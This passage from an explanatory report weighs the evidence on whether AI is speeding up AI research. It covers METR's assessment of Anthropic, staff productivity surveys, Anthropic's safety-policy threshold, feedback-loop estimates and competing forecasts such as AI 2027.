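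This measurement is more relevant to the feedback claim because it covers both research and code, and includes who is in charge. The obvious weakness is that Claude was grading Claude. The method may also understate people's role, because written records miss much of what they decide in conversation.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is hard to convert into a research speedup. If it is a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 35% faster. The speedup could be much larger if Claude also helped with the other 74%.

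An average can also hide large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on figures that OpenAI released in November. Without human help, agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which choice was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64%. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly, so the scores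 don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, and the improvement between models is more informative than either score.

### What staff believe

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce with no AI. The median answer was four times as much. The company thought the true gain was somewhat smaller.

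*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if all its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain this large very unlikely. Someone who thinks mainly of the tasks AI does well could easily report a fourfold gain without being four times as productive overall.

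METR (2026) judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the wording of the questions may have influenced the responses. METR also had its own reason to doubt that people can estimate their uplift.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

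The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers used models that are many generations old, and they knew their own projects so well that an assistant could add little. METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. These estimates probably understate the time saved, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Kwa says that this reluctance eventually made such a trial impossible, and that people in a METR survey estimated their own uplift at a factor of about two.

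The more lasting result is that developers misjudged both the direction and the size of AI's effect, even after finishing the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic employees were voting in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

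METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside study of whether AI progress has sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR staff, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work.

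Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, making it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

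That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Whether progress has doubled also depends on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks, since a ten-point gain may not represent the same improvement among easy tasks as among hard ones. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR's figures don't show which explanation is right. The 1.4 is a better measure of the whole industry than the 1.9.

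Data from unreleased models make it more likely that the rate of progress has changed lastingly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models kept to the faster trend, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

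### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring may have been the cause, and one Anthropic researcher thought it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

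METR thought that other factors had played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. This is a tentative judgement, not a calculation from the scores. If the speed of progress had doubled, an 80% share of the increase would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If progress were 1.4 times as fast, as in the other estimate, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

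Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind this finding is largely hidden too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

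METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR reported that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own line

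The difference between 1.9 and two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its public Risk Report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic expressed less confidence about this in the private version. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators, although Anthropic thought its own central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low.

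In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time METR reported. In its securities filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

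METR and the policy use different baselines, which makes it harder to tell whether progress has doubled by the policy's standard. METR compared recent progress with the average over about a year and a half, which included a fairly slow period for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, even a true doubling of METR's average would be less than a doubling of the policy's baseline.

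Cotra also calculates how much faster researchers must work for the overall rate of progress to double. Part of the progress comes from training compute, which did not start growing faster, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to three times. Better algorithms need experiments as well as researchers, and if the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts this at four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

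That is close to the 12 that staff reported in Slack. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each step of the calculation magnifies any error in the previous one. Suppose that half of progress used to come from algorithms, and that the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of two. Algorithms would then be improving 1.8 times as fast instead of three times, and squaring that gives about three instead of nine.

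### Measures that outsiders could check

Several proposals would make such estimates less dependent on trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

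OpenAI's second report of the year, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), separates research inputs from research outputs. It covers where researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how models score on OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index. The data on time could be particularly useful because Kwa's method depends on how far researchers have moved into or out of coding, which a company can measure directly.

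Companies could also measure how wordy their AI's code is. They could have a model delete every line it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do, then compare how much of each is left. This would remove one of the largest uncertainties in the eightfold figure, though it would not show whether the programs were worth writing.

Researchers can gather some evidence without the companies' cooperation. In August 2026, METR published a note in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to look for an acceleration in discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Counts of discoveries can mislead if people start looking harder or reporting smaller finds.

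### Nine per cent a point, where fifteen is needed

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used their elasticity framework to estimate whether the feedback loop could keep itself going. They measured AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised that productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

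The gains compound, so over 16 points, a gain of 9% per point makes research four times as productive, while a gain of 15% per point makes it more than nine times as productive.

Both percentages are uncertain. The 9% is based on the uplift that engineers report, so it is too high if they exaggerate, as the developers METR studied did in 2025. It could also be out of date, because Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 15% depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how many points a better algorithm adds, and researchers disagree about both.

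A small change in the inputs could move the result across the threshold. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at four in March 2026 and 12 in October. That tripling works out to about 9% per point if its models gained 13 points in between, or 17% if they gained seven. The two polls asked different questions in different ways, so comparing them can't settle which side of the threshold the result falls on.

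To improve the calibration, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data on how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled is compatible with the 9%, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were still growing. Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, which is roughly what Burtsev would call the loop's reproduction number. Each improvement would then lead to another 60% as large, which would lead to another 36% as large as the first, and so on, adding up to 2.5 times the original improvement. As long as growth in staff and compute kept producing new improvements at the old rate, algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback. Cotra infers about the same speed-up in algorithms from METR's result.

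A loop already above the threshold could also have produced a doubling by October 2026, so METR's result can't show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

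## What researchers and forecasters expect

No measurement yet shows whether the feedback loop will keep itself going, so people also rely on forecasts. Most forecasters expect AI to do a much larger share of AI research than it does now. They disagree about whether progress would then keep accelerating, and about when AI will outperform people at most mental work, with dates ranging from the late 2020s to about 2050.

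### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

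Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects.

They disagreed about what happens next. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

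Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new concepts could overcome. Company staff said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. An academic said that colleagues who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and company participants acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities to join companies. Company staff would therefore be more confident than academics even if they had learned nothing from working there.

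The 20 out of 25 result is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The reasons the interviewees gave are more useful.

### Why new data may not settle the argument

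Toner and colleagues describe four pictures of automated research that lay behind the disagreements at their July 2025 workshop, held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The last column of the table below applies each picture to METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

| Picture | What happens as AI does more research | What the doubling would mean |
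| --- | --- | --- |
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, and AI soon overcomes the remaining bottlenecks | Compounding has begun |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but the results are too small to sustain the acceleration | A temporary surge before a plateau |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the others hold back the whole | Progress is approaching a ceiling |
| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do | People have moved on to other work and remain essential |

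Both optimists and sceptics about fast AI progress can explain away awkward results. When models struggle with a mouse and keyboard, optimists can blame poor software tools and say engineers will soon fix them. Sceptics can respond to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do by saying that those tasks are unusually easy to specify and grade, and that quick progress on them would only bring AI to the next obstacle sooner.

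Some evidence could still distinguish between these pictures. If people kept finding new kinds of research work that AI couldn't do, that would support the "expanding pie" picture. Companies could also track how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting research strategy. But Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on the most advanced tasks until shortly before full automation.

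### What surveys have asked

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions. The main question was whether "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

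| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters would disappear, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. The experts may have already expected that success. They thought a threefold acceleration would become more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

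The groups differed far more about the effects on society. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. A gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. There were only 18 participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different.

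The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger, but it isn't a survey of AI researchers. In the round reported in LEAP's *AI for Science* (2025), 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

LEAP designed its November and December 2025 survey around the feedback loop. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

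In spring 2026, LEAP's experts still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be decades away. LEAP defined AGI as AI that does nearly all non-physical work better than 90% of professionals, at no more than five times the cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039.

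### From hours to months

Some forecasters extend a trend instead of asking for opinions. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working month is 167 hours, the trend leads to these time horizons:

| Doubling time | June 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.8 working months | 3.3 | 13 |
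| 3.6 months | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 7 months | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

At the current pace, AI would therefore reach a 50% success rate on six-month tasks by mid-2028. It would reach 80% about six months later if success falls with task length as it does in a METR curve with *k* = 1.2.

The calculation assumes the recent pace will continue. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies could no longer expand it as quickly. The November results showed no slowdown yet.

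It is harder to justify the assumption that a six-month research project resembles a very long version of METR's tasks. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* cautions that those tasks have a clear scope and are easy to score. In a real project, a researcher may discover after two months that the question was a bad one. Even so, the paper's author expects AI to automate AI research by the end of 2028.

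AI can already do some very large software tasks, but it cannot automate research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software jobs that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. It tentatively estimates that, in March 2026, the time horizon for easily checked software tasks was at least a month when someone set the AI up well. Months later, agents still abandoned promising research ideas after poor tests, so a month-long time horizon on such tasks is not enough to automate research.

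The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, once called METR's benchmark the best available for forecasting very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project considered it a serviceable method with large weaknesses, because nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers. It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift:

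*U* = 1 + (*U*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *U*₀ is today's uplift, *t* is the number of months from now and *d* is the doubling time of the part above 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20, the level at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The part above 1 then takes 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of about May 2028.

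If today's uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would move to 2030. Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier after METR reported on Anthropic in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%, and the others in the group had expected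 it later.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) draws a more limited conclusion from the same report. He considers it strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate by itself. The doubling shows that extra research labour can speed up progress considerably before compute holds it back, which counts against the strictest bottleneck theories but doesn't rule out a bottleneck at three or five times the old pace. Davidson's reading is better, because an early date for automation is weak evidence about the returns to research afterwards.

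### *AI 2027* against events

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. The authors chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

| In the scenario | Date | What had happened by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
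| China's best models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | The gap was about seven months |
| China brings its AI research under central control | Mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of this by August |
| The leading company can protect itself from major criminal hackers and insiders | Mid-2026 | The authors judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | By January 2027 | Lifland and colleagues put AI's acceleration of progress five months ahead of the scenario, using METR's estimate |
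| AI makes research ten times faster, and a superhuman AI researcher follows | From mid-2027 | Not yet due |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group put it at 70–90%. These figures depend on how the predictions are combined, and averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February.

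Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) summarises an outside check of the AI 2027 scenario. The check found the forecasts largely correct on the leading companies' revenue, data centre spending, electricity use, coding and hacking, but badly wrong on social, economic and regulatory change. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, names public attention to AI as its biggest error.

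The linguist Emily Bender called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction", and Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI forecasts, called it fiction rather than science. That is unfair to those of its predictions that are specific enough to be proved wrong. But a detailed story is much less likely to come true than any one of its parts. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), arguing that specific hypotheses are useful even when each is unlikely.

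### Company leaders, sceptics and their interests

Company leaders have generally given the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, who expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk, who expected AI to surpass any individual person within about a year. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Apolo, a technology vendor, quotes a co-founder of a leading AI company who sees at least a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028.

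These leaders have an incentive to sound confident. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that this requires managing investors' expectations. But leaders see unreleased models and internal research data, so their forecasts may reflect information that outsiders lack.

Sceptics have interests too. Academics told Field and colleagues that their culture rewards criticism, and a company researcher said that academics fear losing funding if they discuss AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor are well known for arguing that change will be slow. Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, co-founded the company Mechanize, so a commercial interest in AI doesn't always go with short timelines. *AI 2027* was written by people with no model to sell, but their reputations depend on a scenario that they grade themselves.

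### Which forecasts were too slow, and which too fast

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve in tests, whereas forecasts for self-driving cars have mostly overestimated progress. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

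Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress even in programming. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had thought it plausible that time horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. The date Musk predicted also passed without AI that could outperform every person at everything.

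Forecasts of full automation have also changed a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and mid-2028 about three months later. In November he expected the harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. A date that moves by a year or more within a few months is a poor basis for precise plans, even though it is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes.

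Predicting test scores accurately hasn't yet shown whose long-range views are right. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups had largely agreed on the next year's benchmarks but disagreed about what would follow, including whether automated research would accelerate.
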